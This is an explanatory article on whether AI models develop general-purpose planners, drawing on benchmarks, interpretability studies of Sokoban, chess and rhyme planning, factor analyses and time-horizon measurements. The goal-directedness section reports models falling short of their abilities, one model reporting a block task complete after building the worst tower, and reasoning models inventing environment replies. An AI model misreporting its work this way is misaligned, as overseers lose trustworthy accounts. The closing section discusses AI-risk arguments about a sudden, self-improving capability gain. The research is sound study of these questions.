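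OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states that its two changes to the harness "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3". This statement does not cover the games used in training. ARC Prize calls Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalisation, without claiming that they prove general intelligence. Battleday and colleagues, however, speculate that recent models succeed at discovering rules because companies now train them on a vast range of interactive environments, so that a new short game often falls between games the model has already practised.

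The dates of the models' training data fit this suspicion to some extent. Of the models Zeng and colleagues list, none whose data ended before the games' release in March scored above about 20% in the standard harness. Opus 5 and Astra scored higher, and their data ran to May and April respectively. But general progress would produce the same pattern, because newer models usually have newer data. ARC Prize also scored both models on private games, which they could not simply have memorised.

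Results with Schema are evidence that models can finish these games without having seen them in training. Fable 5, whose training data ended in January, finished all 25 public games with Schema, using 57% as many actions as the human baseline. Three of those games had been public since a preview in 2025, but the other 22 had not. The model could still have practiced on similar games, because the preview had also made the format known. Schema's developers could also study the public games, which is why the foundation does not treat public scores as a measure of progress.

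DiG-bench is a further check because its games appeared in August, four months after Astra's data ended. In a basic harness at maximum effort, Astra won an average of 18 of the 21 public games. On the three hardest games, it won only 5 of 27 attempts across all effort settings, and Schema raised this to 17. So Astra could discover the rules of most of these new games and plan with them, but Schema's better way of organising its discoveries still helped a lot where the rules were hardest to find.

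This success would still be real if the model had practised on other games, since people also bring long experience to any new puzzle. The important question for transfer across domains is how far a new world can differ from the practised ones before performance collapses. To measure that, a company would have to train two versions of a model, one with interactive games and one without, and compare them on planning tasks unlike games.

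Even the private ARC-AGI-3 games cover a narrow range of worlds. ARC Prize notes that their goals are fixed and their rules are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. MazeBench also has fairly simple rules but requires far more exploration, and models have not mastered it. Astra collected 23 gems in an ordinary coding harness and 33 with Schema, compared with a median of 29 among the 50 best human players. The top three players each found 80, but each took more than 115,000 actions, while Astra's run with Schema ended after about 28,000.

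## What has been found inside networks that plan

Test scores can show that a network plans, but not much about how it does so. If training produces the kind of search johnswentworth expected, researchers might find the search and its goal in different places in the network. They look for both in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while working on a particular input. Activations change with each new input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

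### Reading a plan and changing it

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict something from a network's activations, such as which way the network will push a box. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may never use it. To find out whether it does, researchers intervene by changing the activations and checking whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

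In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) did both with a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The prediction score in the table is out of 100, and missed cases and false alarms both lower it.

| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Interventions that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Directions in which boxes will move | 86 | 49% |
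| Directions in which the player will move | 72 | 7% |
| Which box comes next | 74 | 6% |
| Which target comes next | 54 | 5% |

Three of the four probes found information that had little influence when researchers changed it. The network seems to plan mainly where the boxes have to go, and the player's movements follow from that.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) also required more than a successful probe to show that a network plans. They define a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

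### How a network plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player must push every box in a walled grid onto a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box in a corner is stuck there. Bush and colleagues studied the same network design as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a paper from the research organisation FAR.AI. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. It learned by reinforcement learning, without being given a search program or a model of the game.

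Bush and colleagues made 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes. They changed the network's activations to mark the short route as squares the player would never enter, and to mark the first step of the long route. When they did this in the last layer, the network took the long route and solved the level 98.8% of the time. With changes of similar size in random directions, it did so 27.8% of the time. In 200 other levels, where a box had a short and a long route to its target, the rates were 80.6% and 4.1%.

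The FAR.AI team worked out where the plan is stored and how it grows. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board. Many of these, which the team calls path channels, each represent a direction. A high number in a "push right" channel means that a box will be pushed right from that square. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones. If one box must cross a square going right and another must later cross it going down, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over.

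To test this interpretation, the team erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, so the network had to recompute their contents from the current board. This cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other channels cut it by only 10.5%. The larger number of path channels (59, versus 37 others) doesn't explain the difference, because erasing 37 path channels chosen at random still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

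Suppose a box is on the first square of a straight corridor and its target is on the sixth. The network begins by marking "push right" on square 1, where the box is, and on square 5, from which a push would put the box on the target. It then extends the path from both ends. The mark on square 1 produces one on square 2, the mark on square 5 produces one on square 4, and the two halves join at square 3. The weights that extend the path are called plan extension kernels. Other kernels let a path turn a corner, but they are weaker, so the network generally extends a path straight ahead first.

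Walls put negative numbers into the path channels. The extension kernels spread these back along the path just as they spread positive ones, which erases the dead end and lets another route replace it. In one level, a path growing backward from the target went up, turned when it met a wall and then ran into a second wall. The negative numbers spread back towards the earlier fork, and the network found the correct route. When the team forced the numbers at the second wall to be positive, the network planned a path through that wall.

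If two routes remain, a strong "push down" signal on a square suppresses "push right" on the same square, and vice versa, until only one stays active. When the team removed the weights that connect two such channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

In this competition, the network normally favours short routes because they join up sooner, not because it measures their length. In one experiment, researchers gave it two nearly finished routes, one 13 squares long and one 7, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares missing, the network chose the shorter one.

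Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. Taufeeque and colleagues counted a process as search only if it produced several plans, estimated the value of each and chose the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not do this. The later work found competing pieces of plans, whose strengths act somewhat like estimates of value. Either way, more computation improves the plan. Making the network wait for six steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7%. It had also learned to walk in circles before moves it could not undo, which gave it more time to compute.

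### The rules and the planner share weights

When the plan extension kernels use a mark on square 1 to produce a mark on square 2, they add a step to the network's plan and also apply the Sokoban rule that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right. A PDDL planner reads such rules from a separate file, but in the Sokoban network the same weights build the plan and encode the moves. If each push moved a box two squares, those weights would have to change.

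The network therefore plans, but nobody could detach its planner and use it to schedule deliveries. The planner is still separate in one sense, because researchers can identify the channels that hold the plan. Some of its mechanisms are also less specific to Sokoban than others. Competition between routes, for example, might work in another grid-based game, although the FAR.AI team studied only Sokoban.

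Within Sokoban, the planner is quite flexible. It accepts targets in new positions, and Bush and colleagues give examples of it planning with extra boxes and with walls that appear or vanish during play. After the FAR.AI team replaced the final stage, which only fits the 10-by-10 boards used in training, the network could play on larger boards. It solved one difficult level at 20 by 20 but failed larger versions of it, because the values in the path channels shrank as paths grew longer. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2 let it solve the level at 40 by 40. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but in the detailed results the plan gets stuck in a loop at that setting.

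This is evidence that the network's planning generalizes across layouts and sizes, but only under one set of rules and with one kind of goal. The network can't be given a different goal, such as keeping every box off the targets. Four more networks of the same design, trained from different starting points, developed similar structures, so the result isn't specific to one training run. But the design applies the same small set of weights at every square, which suits a game where moves work the same way everywhere. The team could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels or explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another.

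### Earlier results from mazes and chess

Before the Sokoban work, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) described how to redirect a network that looks for cheese in a maze. The researchers found 11 channels that track the cheese and edited them to point to other squares. They scored the edits based on how likely the network was to follow the path to the chosen square. Editing a single channel scored an average of 0.647, and editing all 11 scored 0.695. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network must also have tracked it in other ways.

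The maze network thus stores its goal in a form that people can change without retraining the network, which is part of what a retargetable planner needs. But the result doesn't show that the network works out a route in advance, because a network that simply moved towards the cheese wherever the walls allowed would also respond to the edit.

Chess provided better evidence of looking ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested Leela Chess Zero's network without the search program it normally runs with, using puzzles that have one winning move. A probe could identify the player's second move, the one after the opponent's reply, with 92% accuracy. They then replaced activations on the square where this second move would end with activations from a slightly altered position. On average, this lowered the odds of the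 correct first move by an amount that would reduce a 50% probability to about 13%.

Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that it considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, depending on the position. Here, too, the planning contains knowledge of the game. Jenner and colleagues found parts of the network that connect squares a knight could move between, and other parts for bishops and rooks. When they blocked the parts for the piece that made the later move, the network often no longer found the solution.

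A network can find the right move by looking ahead and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. The look-ahead seemed to work normally in these puzzles, but later layers replaced the winning move, often a sacrifice, with a safer one. When the researchers made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

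Sandmann and colleagues' result separates two sources of skill within one network, look-ahead and a general preference for safety. The network looks ahead and finds a move that suits the position, but then rejects it because of the preference for safety, which usually serves it well. A network that fails a planning test may therefore have found a good plan and discarded it.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

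Much of the work on hidden planning in language models concerns rhyme. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The model wrote about hunger "like a starving rabbit", and activations at the end of the first line already represented the word "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model more often ended the second line with "habit" and chose different words leading up to it. Adding activations for "green" could make the line end with "green", although that didn't rhyme.

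In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) turned this idea into two conditions that a model must meet to count as planning a word. The model must have an internal representation that causes it to produce the word later (forward planning), and the same representation must cause it to choose earlier words that lead up to the planned one (backward planning).

A probe's success doesn't establish either condition. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output far ahead, but counting in twos requires no planning. A model completing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and this may cause it to write "Austin" later. But "is" would come next whatever the capital was called, so the model didn't choose that word by planning backward from "Austin".

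A sentence beginning "Someone who handles financial records is" makes a better test. The model has to write "an" before "accountant", and it can choose correctly only if it already has some information about the noun. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a", the more common word, and only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

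In the largest model, features (patterns of activation that each stand for one idea) representing the planned noun "accountant" activated other features that promote "an". Switching off the features for the planned noun made the model worse at writing "an". Strengthening them where a model had failed helped a great deal, even in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so the smaller models had the beginnings of the same mechanism.

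Couplets gave much weaker results. Qwen-3 14B rhymed about 60% of the time, but it usually began the second line with little preparation for the rhyme. Near the end of that line, it retrieved the sound from the first line and chose a word to match. Hanna and Ameisen could change the final rhyme by altering activations at the end of the first line, so the larger models did plan forward. But the new wording did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the original wording had.

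Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They let each model write a second line, then removed the first line and the second line's final word and asked the model to fill in that word again. In every model, the new word fitted the intended rhyme more often than it would by chance, so the words before it must have led towards that rhyme. For example, when the researchers steered one model towards words like "light", it continued "Soaring above" with "bathed in a golden light" instead of "where true joy will sing".

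The two tests may disagree partly because only Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it chose the final word. This steering could hide a small benefit from the preceding words. Both results would also fit models that prepare only the last few words of a line. Hanna and Ameisen found features for words such as "night" that became active early enough to set up a phrase like "in the night".

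### Finding where the model uses the rhyme

Interventions can also give misleading evidence of planning. Maar and colleagues usually steered a model at the last word of the first line. Changing the activations there may alter a plan, or it may only make the model continue as if the first line had ended differently. The line break is a better place to look for a plan, because the model has finished reading the first line and has not yet begun the second.

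In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the two positions by copying activations from a couplet with one rhyme into a couplet with another and counting how often the second line switched to the new rhyme.

| Model | New rhyme after replacing activations at the last word | New rhyme after replacing activations at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
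| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in all four models, but only Gemma-3-27B seems to have used that information at that point. The other three kept drawing on the rhyming word in the first line while they wrote the second. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model, one of those three, has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B.

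Ma and Rui traced rhyme planning in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads, components that copy information from one position in the text to another. When they used only these heads to copy a new rhyme to the line break, the model produced that rhyme in 57% of couplets. This was about 90% of the effect of the best replacement they made in a single layer.

Such mechanisms appear to be specialised. In another model, Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that matter for rhyming but contribute little to answering questions, even though the model also prepares for a noun in that task by choosing "a" or "an". Hanna and Ameisen likewise describe planning in language models as piecemeal, and suggest that a model first learns to plan where planning is common and important for predicting text. One model may therefore have the mechanism for choosing "an" before "accountant" but not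 the one for writing couplets. This evidence favours the view that planning develops separately in each domain, at least for models of this size writing without intermediate reasoning.

### From choosing a word to pursuing a goal

Choosing a rhyme is a very small planning problem. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break. Many different lines can lead to the same rhyme, and an early word rarely makes that rhyme impossible. But in the three-block problem, a planner that begins by putting A on B has to undo that move. A model could choose rhymes well and still be unable to handle steps that interfere with one another.

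A general planner must also be able to take a new state of the world as its goal and work out which actions would bring it about. Replacing the planned word "rabbit" with "green" makes the model produce a different word, but doesn't show that the model has this ability.

These experiments also don't explain how the best language models solve planning tasks with hundreds of steps. Those models write out their reasoning, so their planning may depend partly on the written text. Researchers who looked only at the activations before the first word would miss most of the planning.

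There is some evidence that language models represent more than one possible continuation. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how much a model's internal states reveal about what it will write. The states contained information about text further ahead when the task required it, and about correct continuations that the model did not use. These measurements of statistical dependence do not show that the model compares the alternatives before choosing one.

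### How to find a retargetable planner

A stronger test would use one model that can plan in several formally described domains with meaningless names. Researchers would run it twice from the same starting state with different goals, then copy the activations that represent the goal from one run to the other. If these activations specify the goal, the model should produce a complete plan for the copied goal, including the steps to remove obstacles, even if that goal did not appear in training.

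Such a result would show that the model can change its target within a domain. To find out whether the same planner serves other domains, the researchers would have to locate the parts that turn the goal into a plan, disable them, and test three abilities. The likely results depend on how the model is organised:

| Ability after disabling the parts | One general planner | A separate planner for each domain | Planning mixed with each domain's rules |
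|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in the domain where researchers found the parts | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Planning in other domains | Fails | Survives | Survives |
| Predicting the effect of a single action in the first domain | Survives | Survives | Fails |

The Sokoban network resembles the case in the last column, because its extension kernels both build plans and encode moves. The rhyme experiments suggest that each task has a separate mechanism, but the tasks are too simple to settle the question for planning in general.

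The test would need a control, because disabling almost any important part of a model could harm long tasks in every domain. Researchers could give the damaged model a finished plan and ask it to work out the state after each step. If it also failed at this, the disabled parts might support memory or attention instead of planning. Studies of the multiple-demand network in the brain face the same difficulty.

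A failure to find one shared planner would also be hard to interpret. A transformer may need copies of the same procedure in several layers, so disabling one copy might have little effect. If the model writes out its reasoning, researchers would have to repeat the intervention at many points in the text, since the model could otherwise reread the original goal and return to its old plan.

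## Whether planning varies independently of other abilities across models

Planning and domain knowledge vary independently if some models plan much better than expected from their other scores and others plan much worse. Testing this requires comparing models, and developers and testers have published scores for hundreds of them on dozens of benchmarks. Researchers have looked for separate abilities in these scores, mostly using factor analysis.

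### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis is a method for finding a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. The invented scores below give four models one set of results in law and mathematics and two alternative sets in planning.

| Model | Law | Mathematics | Planning, if it shares the general trend | Planning, if it is independent |
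|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 20 | 80 |
| B | 50 | 45 | 40 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| D | 70 | 75 | 80 | 80 |

If planning follows the same trend as law and mathematics, each step from model A to model D adds 10 points in law, 15 in mathematics and 20 in planning. One number per model is then enough to reproduce the whole table, so a single factor explains all the variance in the scores. If planning is independent, its scores don't correlate with those in law or mathematics, and the factor behind those two subjects explains only two-thirds of the variance when all three tests count equally.

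Factor analysis would not identify the remaining third as a planning ability, because it models only what tests have in common and treats any other variation as specific to a single test. A planning factor could appear only if the table included several planning tests whose scores correlated with one another.

### One factor or eight

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. A single factor explained 75% of the variance in scores. Every benchmark correlated above 0.76 with this factor, so it accounted for at least 58% of the variance on each.

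Haznitrama and colleagues also found an ability that standard benchmarks barely measure. They gave ten models a version of Raven's matrices, a pattern-completion test used with brain-injury patients. Scores on the image version had almost no correlation with the models' average on standard benchmarks (0.09) but correlated strongly with ARC-AGI-2 scores (0.87). The second correlation is based on only six models, so its exact value means little. Pattern completion is not planning, but a planning ability could be equally hard to see in an average of standard benchmarks.

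Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, started by assuming a single ability and checked how well it predicted scores. Their work, from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*. The predicted score is

score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*)),

where *σ* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and *α* controls how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If *α* is 1, a model one unit more capable should score 73%.

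They fitted this formula to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Fewer than a fifth of the possible scores were available, because most models had been tested on only a few benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained 81% of the variance on average. But the errors were systematic. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real programs, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that the two companies concentrate on different skills.

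Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and reported eight factors, none of which is planning. They named the factors general language understanding, entailment and bias, long-document comprehension, instruction following, knowledge of specialist domains, social and ethical judgement, precision, and graduate-level reasoning.

Part of the difference between one factor and eight comes from the studies' methods. Haznitrama and colleagues kept only factors stronger than those that random data would produce. Maimon and colleagues assumed that the factors were uncorrelated and added them until they explained 85% of the variance. They do not claim that eight is the one correct number. Many different sets of factors also fit the same scores equally well, so the factors' names describe one convenient way to divide up the scores.

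In the largest of these studies, *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026), Xie, Xu and colleagues examined 4,272 models and 13,232 multiple-choice questions from 56 subjects in MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. They compared the models' ranking in each subject with their ranking by general ability. The two rankings were almost identical in most subjects, but not in all.

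| Subject | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| Professional psychology | 1.00 |
| Professional law | 0.99 |
| High school physics | 0.91 |
| Abstract algebra | 0.85 |
| Global facts | 0.70 |
| College mathematics | 0.44 |

Some of these departures may be noise, since a model may correctly guess the answer to a hard multiple-choice question. But four mathematics and physics subjects departed from the general trend in a similar direction, which suggests a real quantitative skill. About 98% of the models were community-made variants of a few originals, and half of those with a recorded size had around 7 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the best models. Answering multiple-choice questions also doesn't require a model to produce a plan.

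### Why scores rise together

A common factor does not show that one mechanism produces all the scores, because developers tend to improve many things at once. A new model may have more parameters, more data and more reasoning training than the last, so its planning and knowledge could both improve even if they depended on separate parts of the network.

If planning and knowledge each had a correlation of 0.8 with model size and were otherwise unrelated, their correlation with each other would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found the same average correlation, 0.64, among 19 language and reasoning tasks on a public leaderboard. The average fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size could predict, so size explains some of the correlation but not all of it. The rest could come from a shared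 ability or from differences in data and training that parameter count does not capture.

Kearns also shows that the result depends heavily on how the scores are scaled. With ordinary percentages, one factor explained 72% of the variance shared across tasks. Another scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so a move from 98% to 99% counts for more than a move from 50% to 51%. On that scale, the two largest factors explained 41% and 37%, so no single factor dominated. Adding model size to the analysis barely changed this split.

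In the analysis of percentages, a smaller second factor was strongest on harder tasks such as Tracking Shuffled Objects, in which a model must work out where things end up after a series of swaps. This task resembles checking a plan by stepping through it but does not require the model to find the plan, so the factor is at best evidence about one component of planning.

A better study would test many models on their knowledge and on several kinds of planning task with complete rules and meaningless names. It would compare models of similar size, age and training. Existing comparisons are much less controlled. Some pairs of models score similarly on ARC-AGI-2 but very differently on ARC-AGI-3, though differences in the harness could explain much of that gap.

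### Time horizons in different domains

Long projects seem to depend more on planning than short questions do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model has an even chance of completing. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it, not the time the model takes.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares time horizons on nine existing benchmarks, using measured or estimated times for humans to complete the tasks. For most of the benchmarks, METR fitted a curve in which a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's own software and research tasks, each doubling of task length multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a 100-minute horizon would therefore complete about 35% of 200-minute tasks.

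In 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in programming, mathematics contests and science questions. Their horizons for operating a computer through websites or a screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. This gap does not measure planning alone, because inaccurate mouse clicks were involved in 75% of the failures examined on OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks. But horizons were also short on WebArena, where models could read the structure of a web page as text, so clicking may not fully explain the gap.

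Growth rates varied less across domains than the horizons did. Horizons in programming, mathematics and science doubled every two to six months, and those for computer use grew at a similar rate from a much lower level. That range still allows large differences over a year, from 4-fold growth with a six-month doubling time to 64-fold growth with a two-month doubling time. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system grew far more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

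Improving a general planner, if models have one, could lengthen horizons in many domains at once, but so could training a model separately on each domain. METR points out that benchmark tasks are usually cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to improve performance on them through reinforcement learning. Horizon growth rates may also look more alike across benchmarks than they are across domains in general, because people may tend to build benchmarks in areas where they expect rapid progress.

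Models with higher general capability also tend to have longer time horizons. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. But long tasks also require knowledge and accuracy at each step, so a model may have a longer horizon without being better at planning.

More recent measurements still show large gaps between domains. In January 2026, METR put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Its estimate for the newer Claude Opus 4.5, mostly on software tasks, was 4 hours 49 minutes, although the 95% confidence interval ran from under two hours to more than twenty. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Most of those tasks still came from software engineering,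 machine learning and cybersecurity, so they provide little evidence about whether planning improves equally in other fields.

### Abilities that a model does not use

A model may have the abilities a task requires and still not make full use of them. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) measured this by testing a model on the parts of a task, predicting how well it should do on the whole task, and comparing the prediction with its actual score. They treat the shortfall as a lack of goal-directedness.

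Their measure is

GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*ₘₐₓ − *R*₀),

where *R* is the model's average score, *R*₀ is the average score from acting at random, and *R*ₘₐₓ is the average the model could reach by making full use of its abilities. A value of 1 means that the model uses its abilities fully, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

The tasks use blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In some tasks, the model has to measure the blocks, and each reading has a typical error of 10% of the block's height. The model can take any number of readings and average them.

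| Task | What the model must do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower of two | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, making the lower one as tall as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them and choosing the best |
| Plan and Execute | Choose two towers in the same way, then build them | The same three, and building a chosen arrangement |
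| Combined | Measure the blocks, choose two towers and build them | All of these |

In the two tasks that involve building both towers, each action has a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and there is a 20% chance that an irrelevant Wikipedia passage will appear.

In one run of Plan and Execute, the blocks were 8.86, 5.10 and 8.17 cm tall. They can form two towers in three ways, and the shorter tower is always the block that stands alone. Choosing at random would therefore give an average shorter-tower height of (8.86 + 5.10 + 8.17) / 3 = 7.38 cm. Suppose a model had the following results, with invented percentages, on the subtasks and the whole task.

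| Height of lower tower | Predicted from subtasks | Built in the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 8.86 cm | 90% | 50% |
| 8.17 cm | 10% | 40% |
| 5.10 cm | 0% | 10% |
| Average height | 8.79 cm | 8.21 cm |

The model's goal-directedness would be

(8.21 − 7.38) / (8.79 − 7.38) = 0.59.

The model would achieve a little under three-fifths of the improvement over chance that its abilities allow. In the real run, the model correctly calculated that the 8.86 cm block should stand alone, but then put it on top of another block. After reading a distracting passage about language models, it reported the task complete. Its shorter tower was 5.10 cm tall, the worst possible result.

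Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. The shortfall was clearest in measuring, where every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once.

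A long prompt could make a model less accurate without making it less goal-directed. To test this explanation, researchers led Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so the length of the conversation did not fully explain their weaker performance on the whole task.

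Goal-directedness also differed from performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building an arrangement when that was the only task, but did no better than the other models on Plan and Execute. The models ranked in roughly the same order for goal-directedness on all four tasks. This is limited evidence of a general trait, because all four tasks involve blocks and several share the same subtasks.

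### Effort and planning

Using an ability is different from having it. A model that can think of only one arrangement of the blocks, but builds it as well as it can, could get a full score for goal-directedness despite being a poor planner. Another model might find the best arrangement every time it is asked, yet get a lower score because it measured the blocks less carefully than it could have.

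In practice, the formula does not completely separate the two. A model must see how the subtasks fit together, for example that it should measure before choosing an arrangement, and no subtask tests this. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a model that doesn't see how they fit together will fall short because of poor planning. After reading the records, they concluded that the models nearly always had the right approach. But in the tasks with two towers, some models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

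An experiment with prompts gives better evidence that effort matters. Gemini 2.0 Flash was told either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement raised its score and discouragement lowered it, especially with five blocks. Neither prompt gave advice about planning, so at least part of the difference probably came from the model's effort. However, encouragement did not close the whole gap, and the remainder could include planning failures.

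These results come from models without reasoning training. Reasoning models often invented the environment's replies, which made them hard to evaluate. The exact scores are therefore out of date, but the same problem affects any comparison of planning across models. If one company trains its models to finish quickly and another trains them to keep checking, their planning scores may differ even if the models are equally able to plan.

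### What a model believes about a maze

Poor choices can also come from mistaken beliefs about the world. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to detect such mistakes by combining tests of a model's behaviour with probes of its activations. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, grids between 7 and 15 squares wide. The model could see the whole grid and had to reach a goal one move at a time. Its moves were less accurate on larger grids and on grids with more walls.

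Arghal and colleagues then trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations before it began reasoning. The probe identified about 75% of squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions, but recovered the walls less well. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. They conclude that many apparent failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

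This figure is less convincing than it looks. On an open grid with the goal diagonally ahead, two of the four possible moves bring the model closer, so many wrong moves would match an inaccurate map by chance. Across grid sizes, the model's moves also agreed with the real grid more often (87%) than with the reconstructed one (83%). If the reconstruction accurately recorded what the model believed, it should have predicted the model's moves at least as well as the real grid did. Allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal raised the agreement, but also made agreement easier to achieve.

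Another probe predicted several of the model's next moves at once. It identified the next move 66% of the time from activations after the model had reasoned, up from 42% before. But it predicted longer sequences better from activations before reasoning. It got all of the first five moves right 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. The activations therefore contain a little information about a route several moves ahead. The researchers could alter the model's choices only by changing the activations in every layer at once, so they could not establish that the model uses the particular information their probes found.

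One failure in the behavioural tests had little to do with finding a route. The model succeeded every time it needed a key to open a door, but when there was a key and no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Three-quarters of its wrong moves in that test took it towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from games that keys are worth collecting, so domain knowledge seems to have led a capable planner away from its goal.

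The study covers only one model, so it cannot show whether these abilities vary independently. Repeating it on models of similar size but different training could reveal a double dissociation, in which one model has an accurate map but chooses poor routes, while another has an inaccurate map but chooses routes that are good according to that map.

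## What arguments about AI risk assume about planning

### A sudden gain in many domains

A system that knows a great deal but plans badly could become much more capable through better planning alone. johnswentworth lists this among the consequences of general-purpose search. Once a system learned to search, it might improve rapidly in many domains, especially if it already had many widely useful heuristics.

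Suppose a model completes a project only if it has the relevant facts and makes a workable plan. In each of 50 fields, it has the facts 90% of the time and makes a workable plan 10% of the time, independently, so it completes 9% of projects. If the model uses one planner for all 50 fields and that planner's success rate rises to 90%, the model completes 81% of projects in every field. If it uses a separate planner for each field, the same improvement to one planner leaves the other 49 fields at 9%.

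The argument therefore depends on planning ability transferring across domains. It also requires planning ability to vary somewhat independently of knowledge, because planning has to lag behind knowledge before it can catch up. It does not require a separate planning component, since a change spread across the whole network could have the same effect.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the economist Robin Hanson began debating a more extreme version in 2008. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to improve its own design could far surpass everything around it within weeks or hours. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, his summary after the two met on stage in 2011, Hanson wrote that the key issue is how powerful the undiscovered insights are into thinking in general, rather than into thinking about particular topics. If a few are very powerful, the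 first AI built on one might find the others, then learn specific knowledge faster than the rest of the world combined.

Yudkowsky pointed out that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and that humans completely outstripped chimpanzees, their close relatives. Hanson answered that abilities can correlate because they complement one another or depend on the same resource in brain chemistry, and that humans pulled ahead by accumulating knowledge through culture. Benchmark scores can likewise rise together without a shared planner. Hanson also cited research finding that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and Lenat's conclusion that a system learns faster the more it already knows.

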